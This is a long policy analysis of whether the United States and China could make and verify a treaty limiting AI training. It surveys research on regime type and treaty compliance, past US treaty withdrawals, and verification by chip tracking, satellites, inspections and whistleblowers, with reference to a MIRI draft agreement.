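For some decades after Mao, China fitted Weeks's description of a one-party government fairly well. Party elders forced out two party leaders, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. Hu Jintao shared power with the rest of the Politburo and gave up the party leadership after ten years.

Xi has removed many of these constraints. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader and his allies filled the party's top committee. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice chairs of the commission that commands the armed forces. Weeks classified a government as a personal dictatorship partly by whether the leader controlled the security services and whether high office depended on his favor, and she included party governments that had a strongman. By those standards,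 China may have moved from the second row of her table toward the last.

Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, found that most kinds of autocracy differed little or not at all from democracies in signing and keeping treaties. The exception was "bossism", a party dictatorship dominated by one man. Bosses signed more treaties than democracies did but were less likely to comply with them. Governments of every kind were also less likely to keep treaties with bosses, so distrust may reduce compliance on both sides.

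If Xi is a boss in this sense, Chyzh's result is the best statistical support for doubting that he would keep a limit on AI. But the reason for doubt would be his dominance of the party, not the party's monopoly on power, so a return to collective leadership would remove it without an election.

Concentrated power can also help a negotiator, because a leader with no serious rivals can accept a concession that his colleagues dislike. *Cost of Compliance, Autocratic Time Horizon, and Investment Treaty Formation*, which covers treaties signed between 1971 and 2009, found that autocrats who expected to rule for a long time were more willing to bind themselves to protect foreign investors. They could expect to still be in power when the investment arrived. Xi is 73 and has not publicly named a successor, so he may still expect to benefit from an agreement that takes years to produce results.

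Audience costs might not keep either country to a limit on AI, because they work only if the people who can punish the leader want the agreement kept. American hawks and Chinese generals might welcome their leader's decision to abandon the limit, particularly if they thought the other side was cheating.

### Cooperation, alliances and weapons treaties

In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (1999), Brett Ashley Leeds starts from the idea that political institutions affect how credibly leaders can commit to future policies. Leeds tests a formal model against Cold War records of how pairs of countries treated each other. Pairs of democracies and pairs of autocracies both cooperated more than mixed pairs. The United States and China are a mixed pair, the kind that cooperated least. Tallberg and Vikberg make a related argument in *Autocratic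 and Democratic Clubs* about why governments seek out others of their own type in international organizations.

Charles Lipson makes the broadest case that democracies keep agreements more reliably in *Reliable Partners* (2003). He argues that open debate lets foreigners judge whether a promise will last, that constitutions hinder sudden policy changes, and that voters can punish leaders who break their word. He relies more on historical argument than on statistics and mainly tries to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, so the book is less useful for judging agreements between a democracy and a dictatorship. Still, his point about openness suggests that Beijing could monitor American compliance more easily than Washington could monitor China's.

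In 2014 Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared types of autocracy, using a large computer-coded record of international events from 1990 to 2004. They found that one-party governments cooperated more than military or personal dictatorships. This fits Weeks's account, but the record includes friendly statements and visits as well as substantial agreements, and a government can make friendly gestures while breaking its agreements.

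Alliances are a harder test because honoring them can mean going to war. In a 2003 study Leeds found that democracies were less likely to break alliance commitments, while major powers were more likely to. A year later Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found instead that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid. They argued that elections bring in new leaders and new majorities who may not want to fight for an old promise. These conflicting results are reason enough to be cautious about any general claim.

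The most comparable evidence for an agreement limiting AI comes from treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Tokhi (2014), in *When Do Dictators Comply with International Security Treaties?*, studied Middle Eastern countries' compliance with the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. Under the chemical and biological treaties, autocracies whose rulers had faced institutional constraints for at least 35 years had a predicted 70 percent chance of complying, compared with 46 percent where rulers faced few limits. The difference was larger for the nuclear treaty.

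Alexandros Tokhi also found better compliance where political factions competed over policy and where groups that depend on trade were larger. In Iran, his example, factions that wanted trade led nuclear policy from 2003, when the country halted uranium enrichment, and compliance worsened after hard-liners took over. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation*, similarly found that autocracies more central to the network of trade agreements were less likely to start armed disputes.

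These results have mixed implications for China, which has a huge export sector that sanctions could badly hurt but little open competition over policy. Middle Eastern governments are also an odd sample for predicting how a nuclear superpower will behave.

### Why compliance rates can mislead

Governments choose which agreements to join, and many join those they already intend to keep. Suppose 80 of 100 countries don't want a particular weapon and 20 do. A treaty bans it, and 76 of the countries that don't want it sign, along with four that do. The treaty has no effect, so all 20 countries that want the weapon build it. Yet 95 percent of members comply, while 80 percent of nonmembers build the weapon.

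The same problem can make democracies and autocracies seem to differ when they don't. In this second invented example, every country has joined the agreement, and a tempted country is equally likely to cheat whatever its type of government.

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 50 |
| Members tempted to cheat | 10 | 25 |
| Members that cheat (40% of those tempted) | 4 | 10 |
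| Compliance rate | 92% | 80% |

The 12-point gap comes entirely from differences in the temptation to break agreements. Autocracies might be tempted more often because, for example, they have more hostile neighbors. In an AI agreement, both Washington and Beijing would be strongly tempted, so the average for all democracies would be a poor guide to American behavior.

Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments generally complied with it. Jana von Stein reanalyzed the evidence in 2005 and concluded that much of the apparent effect of accepting the rule came from the kind of country that accepted it.

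The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is another difficult case. The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has formally found six countries in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None was a democracy when it broke the rules. But India and Israel, both democracies, built nuclear weapons without breaking the treaty because they never joined it. South Korean scientists secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, when the country was a democracy, but the board expressed serious concern without declaring a breach.

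In "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty from the choice to join it. Using data from 1970 to 2000, they estimated each country's general willingness to join treaties and adjusted for it when comparing members with nonmembers. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that an arms treaty can change behavior, though no statistical adjustment can fully capture a government's secret intentions.

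Some governments also join agreements they plan to break. Hollyer and Rosendorff, in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?*, argue that dictators sign that treaty and then deliberately violate it to show their domestic opponents how determined they are. A US–China agreement to limit AI would offer less opportunity for this, because a violation would harm a powerful foreign rival that could retaliate.

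### American withdrawals

The United States has repeatedly left agreements after a change of president. Two of the three agreements below allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if its supreme interests were at risk, so the United States was free to leave them.

| Agreement | Made under | Ended under | Had the other side complied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon, 1972 | George W. Bush, 2002 | Yes, after the Soviet Union corrected its radar breach |
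| Iran nuclear agreement | Obama, 2015 | Trump, 2018 | Yes, on the main limits, according to inspectors |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Reagan, 1987 | Trump, 2019 | No, Russia had built a banned missile |

The Iran withdrawal is the most damaging to American credibility. Washington decided to restore sanctions less than three years after the deal, while Iran was still keeping to its main limits. The Trump administration could argue that the deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty, but the United States had voted for the United Nations Security Council resolution endorsing it. In 2019, by contrast, Washington left the INF Treaty, which Russia was already violating. Bush's 2002 withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was lawful, but it ended a limit on missile defenses that Russia wanted to keep.

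Audience costs did not prevent any of these withdrawals. Trump had attacked the Iran deal in his 2016 campaign, so keeping it would have angered his supporters more than leaving it. Bush won reelection two years after leaving the missile defense treaty. Voters may hold presidents to their own promises, but they have less reason to punish a new president for dropping a predecessor's.

*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, by Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith, explains how elections could make agreements stronger. In their model, if a leader cheats, foreign governments refuse to cooperate until that leader leaves office. Citizens then remove the leader if doing so would harm them less than losing the cooperation. The mechanism should work better in the United States than in China, where removing Xi would be very difficult. But it depends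 on voters valuing the agreement, and many Americans did not value the Iran deal.

A change of leader can be even more disruptive in an autocracy. Leeds, Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied alliances from 1919 to 1989 and found that governments broke them more often after a new leader with a different base of support came to power. This effect was much weaker in democracies, which fits the history of the two missile treaties, each of which survived several changes of president. However, democracies change leaders more often. The American presidency has changed hands three times since Xi took over the party in 2012. If each new president had an 80 percent chance of keeping an agreement, the agreement would have a 51 percent chance of surviving all three changes.

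An agreement's durability also depends on its legal form. A treaty is hard to obtain because it needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, while a president can drop most political commitments alone. The 2026 understandings on AI are all political commitments. Even Senate approval did not stop Bush from withdrawing from a treaty without another vote. Congress tried to prevent this for NATO in 2023 with a law that bars a president from leaving without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Beijing could ask for similar protection in a serious AI agreement, though few presidents would welcome it.

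### How much regime type predicts

A negotiator who knows little else about a state can use its regime type to make a rough first guess about whether it will keep an agreement. Weeks and Tokhi both found gaps of more than 20 percentage points, but these were between kinds of dictatorship.

Evidence about a particular country should soon outweigh a first guess based on its regime type. Suppose Tokhi's figures of 70 and 46 percent were the starting chances that two governments would comply with an AI limit. Suppose also that a complying government had a 95 percent chance of passing each yearly inspection and a violating one had a 40 percent chance. After three clean inspections, the estimates would rise to 97 and 92 percent, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to five. The first guess would matter more if inspectors kept missing the same hidden site.

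These studies also provide little evidence about how the terms of a particular bargain affect compliance. *Credible Commitments and International Cooperation* (Leeds 2000) uses a formal model to identify when an agreement is self-enforcing and when added provisions can change the parties' incentives. Two governments that would break a loose AI agreement could therefore keep one with staged concessions and quick penalties. None of the studies covers a limit on a technology that both of the world's strongest powers consider decisive.

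The two governments might also fail to keep an agreement in different ways. The United States is more likely to leave openly after an election, while China could more easily remain a member and cheat in secret. China would therefore want protection against sudden withdrawal, and the United States would want inspections. A notice period could help with both, but if AI capability doubles every four months, as McGuire estimates, it would nearly triple during a six-month notice period. The notice would protect the other side only if the limits and inspections continued until it ran out.

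## Whether limits on AI could be checked inside China

The United States would need a way to detect secret Chinese violations of an AI agreement. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News in September 2026 that, unlike in the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, nobody could check whether China kept a promise about AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press.

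Sacks is mostly right about small secret projects but mostly wrong about large data centers. Satellites can reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 advanced chips, and inspectors could count the chips in any building China let them enter. But nobody has a dependable way to find a few hundred chips in an ordinary building. How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids and how many other secrets the two countries would risk exposing.

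### How much inspectors may learn

An inspector who enters a military base to look for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to limiting arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough that a cheater would probably get caught (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting country would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned (the security requirement).

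An invented example shows how these requirements can clash. It uses the earlier payoffs for governments that put the danger of losing control of AI at 5 percent. China gets 3 points for complying, 4 for cheating undetected and 0 if the United States catches it cheating, so it does better by complying only if the chance of detection is above 25 percent. The United States also gets 3 points while the deal lasts, and it will stay only if it would get less by quitting and using what its inspectors have learned.

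| Access that China grants | Chance of detecting cheating | US payoff from quitting if the data centers do only civilian work | US payoff from quitting if they also do military work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Inspectors count the chips | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Inspectors also check what the chips compute | 70% | 2 | 5 |
| Inspectors go anywhere at any time | 95% | 4 | 6 |

A deal is possible if the data centers do only civilian work. China can then let inspectors count the chips, and perhaps check what they compute, and both countries do best by keeping their word. If the same buildings also do military work, the United States would learn so much from even a count of the chips that quitting would be worth 4 points. China would foresee this and keep the inspectors out, but the chance of detecting cheating would then be only 10 percent, so no deal is possible, although both governments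 would prefer one to a race.

More thorough inspections would make the problem worse where military computing is involved. China could instead move that computing to other buildings, if the United States had some way to check that no forbidden training was hidden there.

A stronger temptation to cheat can also prevent a deal. If undetected cheating were worth 12 points to China, the chance of detection would have to exceed 75 percent. Only inspectors who could go anywhere would achieve that, and they would learn enough to make quitting worthwhile for the United States even in the civilian case. This is a serious problem for AI, where the temptation could be very strong. But Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would be possible however great the temptation.

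Their historical cases fit this account fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Washington therefore never became confident that Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the 2003 war. If China refused to admit inspectors to a data center, the refusal would be similarly hard to interpret.

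The theory predicts that China will be hard to inspect. Because the state controls the press, inspectors may learn things about corruption, the economy or disputes within the army that newspapers in an open country would already have printed. But commercial companies such as Alibaba own many of China's data centers, so inspecting those centers should expose less than inspecting weapons factories would.

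The best way around the trade-off is an instrument that checks for one thing and reveals little else. INF Treaty inspectors, for example, used a detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the similar SS-25 by the neutrons each gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Counting chips is the nearest substitute, which is one reason most proposals start with it.

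### Counting chips

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors at these factories could register each chip and follow it to a declared data center. Most of the factories are outside China, so the United States and its allies could do much of this without Beijing's consent. They would need consent to monitor China's own chip factories, which will matter more as their output grows. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

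Chips that already exist are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it could attribute another 1.1 million only to China as a whole. It matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies should do better. But Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's agreement, estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and sales records would show only where those chips were first sold.

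The draft would give each government 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s. It would also require 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips and an update to the register every 90 days. Inspectors could then compare the register with manufacturers' sales records. A large discrepancy would give them reason to ask for an explanation, but it would not prove that Beijing was cheating, since smuggling could also explain it.

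### Satellites and power lines

Satellites can be used to spot large data centers in China without its permission. A large data center gives off a lot of heat and has conspicuous cooling equipment and electrical substations. One with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a small city, and the power lines that feed it are visible even in public satellite images.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable only down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. The table shows how easy Scher and colleagues think each cluster would be to find and how long they estimate it would take to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in their draft. The times are for a fast, low-precision number format and would double at standard precision.

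| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the ceiling | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | About a day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult |

Satellites alone could not enforce that ceiling. A secret site with 5,000 H100s would be too small for them to find reliably, yet in a year it could complete a training run almost 160 times as large as the ceiling allows. A higher ceiling, which could be broken only with tens of thousands of chips, would be much easier to enforce by satellite, but it would also permit more powerful systems.

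Any such ceiling would become harder to enforce as training methods improved. If they keep improving threefold each year, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today will take about 1,000 in a little over two years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the first part of an AI agreement to fail would be the search for hidden chips. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the detail was about monitoring known sites.

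A satellite image also cannot show whether a building's chips are training a forbidden model or running an existing chatbot, so somebody has to go inside to find out.

### Inside the data center

Inspectors could start work almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centers as "currently deployable", although they require many staff and cannot monitor a site continuously. Cameras and seals could cover the time between visits. According to Scher and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

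Unlike counting a company's chips, checking what they compute can reveal a great deal about its models. For any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft would let officials examine all the training code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The officials would be supervised and could not take copies away.

Researchers are working on checks that expose less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method in which the operator of a declared cluster would use fingerprints of the data going in and out to try to prove that it had run no undeclared work. The two sides would not need a processor that both trusted. But the method provides only raw evidence, and somebody would still have to establish that the declared work was allowed. It also cannot find undeclared clusters.

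Two simpler checks are possible. Inspectors could have a sample of the declared work rerun and compare the results. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training a model with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than using a finished one.

Chips could also transmit their location or record how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions of these features secure enough to resist a government would take two to five years to develop, while weaker ones might take months. In 2025, more than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. Adding these features to existing chips could take another year or two.

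China might not accept these chips even if they worked. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Washington would presumably be just as suspicious of a reporting device made by Huawei.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that physical access can often make up for inadequate technology. The MIRI draft would require an operator to switch off a cluster if no method can show what it is doing, and inspectors would confirm that it stays off. This would work with present technology, but it is expensive. Immature technology also pushes governments toward the most intrusive inspections, which are the most likely to fail the security requirement. Better verification technology would therefore make a deal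 easier to reach and to check.

The draft has a serious weakness in its rules for surprise visits, which are needed to check undeclared sites. Once its Executive Council approves a "challenge inspection", the country concerned must admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But approval requires consensus, so China could veto an inspection of its own site. It could also reject individual inspectors. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, but that rule would not help in a council of two. A better rule might let either government demand a visit and treat a refusal as grounds for leaving the agreement.

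### Engineers, spies and whistleblowers

Satellites may miss a small secret project, but it still needs people to install its chips and write its code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests interviewing researchers and those close to them, and using financial intelligence to detect unusual hiring or chip rentals. Intelligence agencies have used similar methods to look for secret weapons programs. Of these methods, only official interviews need Beijing's consent, but it is hard for American spies to work in China.

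*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, including whistleblower programs, which can still help when a cluster is too small for other methods. Even weak checks are useful in combination. If two checks each had a 15 percent chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have a 28 percent chance, which would meet the 25 percent requirement in the example, as long as the same trick could not defeat both.

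The MIRI draft tries to protect whistleblowers by setting up confidential reporting channels, offering asylum and safe travel to them and their families, and making retaliation a violation of the agreement. A Chinese engineer already abroad could probably rely on these protections, but one still in China would have to trust the government he had just exposed not to punish him. The draft also lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews with foreign inspectors, to prevent misconduct. Few engineers would admit in front of a Chinese official that they were working on a secret state project.

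The table sorts the methods by what they need from China.

| Method | What it can detect | Readiness in 2026 | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power monitoring | Large data centers | In use | Nothing |
| Foreign intelligence | Hidden projects of any size, with luck | In use | Nothing |
| Tracking chips made abroad | Chips that go missing after production | Feasible now | Nothing until the chips enter China |
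| Tracking chips made in China | The same | Feasible now | Access to factories |
| Inspection of large sites | Missing or extra chips | Deployable now | Access to buildings |
| Checks on declared training runs | Forbidden training at known sites | Partly still research | Access to records and equipment |
| Chip-based reporting | Chips in the wrong place or use | Weak versions within months, strong ones years away | Acceptance of the chips or updates |
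| Interviews with engineers | Secret projects and false declarations | Feasible now | Private access and a credible promise not to punish anyone |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Feasible now | Enough openness for people to report safely |

Most of these methods need either nothing from China or its consent to specific kinds of access, and none needs elections. Only whistleblowing, and to some extent interviewing, depends on how safely Chinese people can speak, but these two matter most for small projects, where the other methods are weakest. So the present government could accept a limit on very large training runs, and outsiders could check compliance reasonably well. A ban on research into better training methods, which MIRI also wants, would be much harder to verify unless China became more open, because a few people with ordinary computers might be able to break it.

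### Enforcement by the Communist Party

Foreign inspectors could visit only a small fraction of the places where chips might be kept, so Chinese officials would have to do most of the enforcement, without an independent regulator. An agency that found a violation by a favored company could come under pressure from ministers, provincial leaders and the company itself.

The party can, however, control companies more quickly than most independent regulators can. In November 2020, Beijing halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a finance company, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have been the largest share sale in history. A company would almost certainly stop training a model if the leadership wanted it to.

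Making thousands of smaller operators obey is harder, as China's ban on Bitcoin mining showed. Miners earn the digital currency by running rooms full of specialized chips, so the ban is a fairly close precedent for a limit on AI computing. China had almost half of the world's mining capacity in April 2021, shortly before the crackdown began. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's measured share fell to zero in July and August but was back above 20 percent in September. Many miners had probably kept running and disguised their location.

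Some miners had help from officials. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for taking bribes and for abusing his power to support a mining company. His administration had hidden the company's activities with false statistics and misleading electricity records. A local government that wanted to keep an AI laboratory could do the same, so foreign inspectors should not rely on provincial power data alone. AI training is easier to police in one respect, because large training runs work best with the chips close together, while miners can scatter their machines.

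Foreign inspectors and the party leadership would both want to prevent this kind of evasion. China's civil nuclear industry suggests how they could work together. IAEA inspectors there deal with the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Neither is independent of the party, and the system relies instead on technical competence and outside checks. An AI agreement could similarly attach foreign inspectors to the central teams that Beijing already sends to bypass local officials. The international body could also give provincial offices standard instruments and training, which would let it observe them without openly accusing them of dishonesty. Beijing could hold the party committees inside technology companies responsible for the accuracy of each company's declarations.

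The party's power probably makes unauthorized violations less likely, but it would also make it easier for the leadership to hide violations it ordered. The United States would have to rely on satellites, intelligence and surprise inspections to detect a secret state project, and all three work best against large projects.

### Chinese inspectors in American data centers

The United States would have to accept the same checks. Under the MIRI draft, Chinese inspectors would be present at American training sites, and no training run in the monitored range could begin without their written approval. Anthropic and OpenAI, which restrict access to their models in China, would have to let foreign officials see their code and data.

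Americans already accept some intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector on site. But these inspectors work for the American government, and Chinese inspectors would be much less welcome, especially while Washington is accusing Chinese companies of copying American models.

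When Congress put the chemical weapons treaty into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse foreign inspectors access to an American site if the inspection might threaten national security. If an American AI law contained the same exception, China would want one too, and either government could use it to keep inspectors out of the most important sites.

Military and intelligence data centers would cause the hardest arguments. The MIRI draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic instruments and fewer foreign visitors. But if the National Security Agency got an exemption, it would be hard to deny one to the People's Liberation Army. American companies currently have better models, so they have more to lose from exposing their methods, and the US government might well be the first to refuse an inspection.

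## What a policy of seeking political change in China would do

Outsiders could verify a limit on very large training runs without a change in China's political system. Americans who still want political change have three options. Washington could refuse serious limits until China changes by itself. It could press the present government to tolerate critics and publish more. Or it could work to end Communist Party rule.

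If the United States waited for political change in China before seeking an AI agreement, dangerous AI might arrive first. Working to end Communist Party rule would give the Chinese government a reason to keep inspectors out. Encouraging openness in China has fewer drawbacks, as long as an AI agreement does not depend on that effort succeeding.

The United States treated political change in the Soviet Union as a goal but not as a condition for arms control. In January 1983 Reagan signed NSDD-75, a directive directing officials to promote a more pluralistic Soviet system and to negotiate agreements that served American interests. Less than five years later he signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union, which was still under communist rule.

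Attaching political conditions to trade with the Soviet Union had mixed results. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, which became law in January 1975, denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Within two weeks, the Soviet government rejected its trade agreement with the United States. The number of Jews it allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to 13,000 in 1975, then rose to about 51,000 in 1979, when it hoped the US Senate would approve a new arms treaty. Outside incentives may have helped, but allowing emigration is a much smaller concession for a government than giving up power.

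### How long the party might last

The Chinese Communist Party belongs to an unusually durable group of dictatorships. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022) counts 355 autocracies since 1900. Only 20 of them came to power through a violent revolution from below and then tried to transform society. Of these revolutionary regimes, 71 percent lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the others.

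Levitsky and Way think that early wars and foreign threats strengthen the revolutionary regimes that survive them. Their leaders rarely defect, their armies are loyal to the party, and they have destroyed most organizations that could lead an opposition, all of which protects them against splits, coups and mass protest. The pattern holds after statistical controls for growth, oil wealth and type of autocracy. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, using data from 1900 to 2015. But the sample is small, with only 20 regimes.

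These strengths also fade. Unity among the leaders weakens first, as the founders die and threats recede. Later generations of officers may also be less willing to fire on crowds. Surveillance lasts longer, and China has improved its own. The party has ruled for 77 years, three years longer than the Soviet Communist Party. Of the 20 revolutionary regimes, only Mexico's lasted longer than China's, and it lost power in 2000 after 85 years.

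The party is still in power, and forecasts of its decline have a poor record. Gilley (2003), in *China's Changing of the Guard*, argued that the party's resilience had limits. About ten years later Andrew Nathan, the political scientist who coined the phrase "authoritarian resilience", reported a growing consensus that the party was near those limits, according to an article in Modern China Studies.

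China is more likely to get a new leader than a new political system. In a 2021 study, Richard McGregor and Jude Blanchette described four ways Xi's rule could end: a handover in 2022 (which did not happen), a planned retirement in 2027 or 2032, a coup, or sudden death or incapacity. The party could survive any of these. If Xi takes another five-year term at the party congress due in 2027, he will be 79 when that term ends. His successor might be more open, or might feel too insecure to offer concessions to Washington.

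Forecasts of when highly capable AI will arrive vary widely. The AI Futures Project's Plan A implies that, without a deal, superintelligence would arrive around 2030. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", gives a median of 2050 among experts, using a demanding definition of such AI and assuming that it arrives this century.

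The table shows the chance that party rule in China ends before each date, using constant yearly risks of about 1.1 and 5.4 percent calculated from Levitsky and Way's 30-year survival figures.

| AI forecast | At the rate for revolutionary regimes | At the rate for other autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 4% | 20% |
| October 2032 | 7% | 28% |
| 2050 | 24% | 74% |

An old revolutionary regime that has lost some of its early strengths probably falls between the two columns. If general AI arrives by 2032, political change in China is therefore unlikely to come first. Waiting for that change makes more sense for someone who expects general AI in 2050, although AI could become dangerous well before it meets the institute's definition.

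### What usually follows a dictatorship

The end of party rule would not necessarily bring democracy. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, studied 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010, and more than half of those that broke down gave way to another autocracy. They count a regime as having broken down when its basic rules change, including who can become leader, so the Iranian revolution of 1979 counts but a handover within a ruling party does not.

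China's chances look better than that average. Between 1990 and 2010, about two-thirds of the dominant-party regimes that fell became democracies, compared with about half of the personal dictatorships. At the two-thirds rate, the chance of a democratic transition in China by October 2032 would be between 4 and 19 percent, depending on which column of the table is more accurate.

How a regime ends seems to matter even more. Fewer than one in five regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, rebels or invaders became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. This comparison does not control for wealth or other differences, so a peaceful exit may reflect favorable conditions rather than cause democracy. But the comparison still gives Washington a reason to prefer reform by insiders to a violent collapse.

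Of the 16 countries that were communist in 1988, five broke up or merged into other states, five became democracies, five kept their communist-led governments, and Afghanistan fell into warlordism. Of the new countries that the breakups produced, 12 democratized immediately and nine became autocracies.

A leader's likely fate after losing power affects how hard he fights to keep it. Sixty-nine percent of personal dictators who lose power are exiled, imprisoned or killed, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. By concentrating power, Xi may have given himself more to fear from losing it. Geddes and colleagues cite research finding that dictators who expect punishment are more likely to start wars. If US pressure made Xi think he was about to lose power, it could therefore increase the danger to Taiwan.

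### Regime change from abroad

Governments that remove foreign leaders by force seldom create democracies. *Forced to Be Free*, by Monten and Downes, examined 70 cases from the twentieth century and compared the target countries with similar ones that had kept their leaders, so that the poverty of many targets would not distort the result. According to the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, intervention did little on average to make the targets more democratic, and democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones.

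Foreign-imposed regime change had better results where the intervener built new institutions and the country was economically developed, was ethnically homogeneous or had previously been democratic. China is a middle-income country and more than 90 percent of its people are Han Chinese, so it might have better prospects than Iraq did in 2003, although it has almost no experience of national democracy. But foreigners most easily overthrow governments that are weak and poor, unlike China's.

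The choice of cases may make intervention look worse than it is. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, points out that the data leave out peacekeeping missions after civil wars, some of which led to democracy, and American efforts to liberalize allies such as El Salvador without deposing their leaders. But the data also exclude failed attempts to remove a government, which would make intervention look better than it is.

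Lindsey O'Rourke's book *Covert Regime Change* identifies 64 covert and six overt American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, according to Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) in *Roundtable 13-3*. Only 39 percent of the covert attempts replaced the leader, and the United States succeeded most often against weak democracies that were already its allies. The new governments were no less likely to have a military dispute with the United States over the next decade than governments it had left alone. When an attempt failed, such disputes became considerably more likely.

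China has been a target of such a policy before. In the early 1950s the Central Intelligence Agency dropped Chinese agents into Manchuria to organize resistance. In November 1952 Chinese forces shot down a plane that was trying to pick one of them up and captured two American officers, John Downey and Richard Fecteau. China held Fecteau for 19 years and Downey for 20.

O'Rourke's results are a poor test of democracy promotion because, as she is quoted in *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), the United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert operations. They are better evidence that new rulers do not reliably become friendly to the United States. Downes and O'Rourke, in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, found that imposed regime change damages relations with the intervener more often than it improves them. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, examined two centuries of cases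 and found that it made civil war more likely and did not make conflict between the intervener and the target country less likely.

These studies cover invasions, coups and secret operations. Pottinger and Gallagher reject force and subversion, so the findings do not refute the case for their policy. Supporting uncensored internet access or speaking up for imprisoned lawyers is much milder, and its effects are harder to measure.

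### What Libya's fall did for disarmament

A ruler who expects foreigners to overthrow him has a reason to keep anything that might deter them. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programs in return for aid and better relations with the West. In March 2011, with UN Security Council authorization, the United States and its allies began bombing his forces, which were attacking a rebellion. Rebels captured and killed him that October.

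Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's Foreign Ministry called the 2003 disarmament bargain "an invasion tactic to disarm the country", as quoted in National Review's *This is frightening* (2011). Mark Toner, an American spokesman, replied that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its disarmament (Hwang, 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*).

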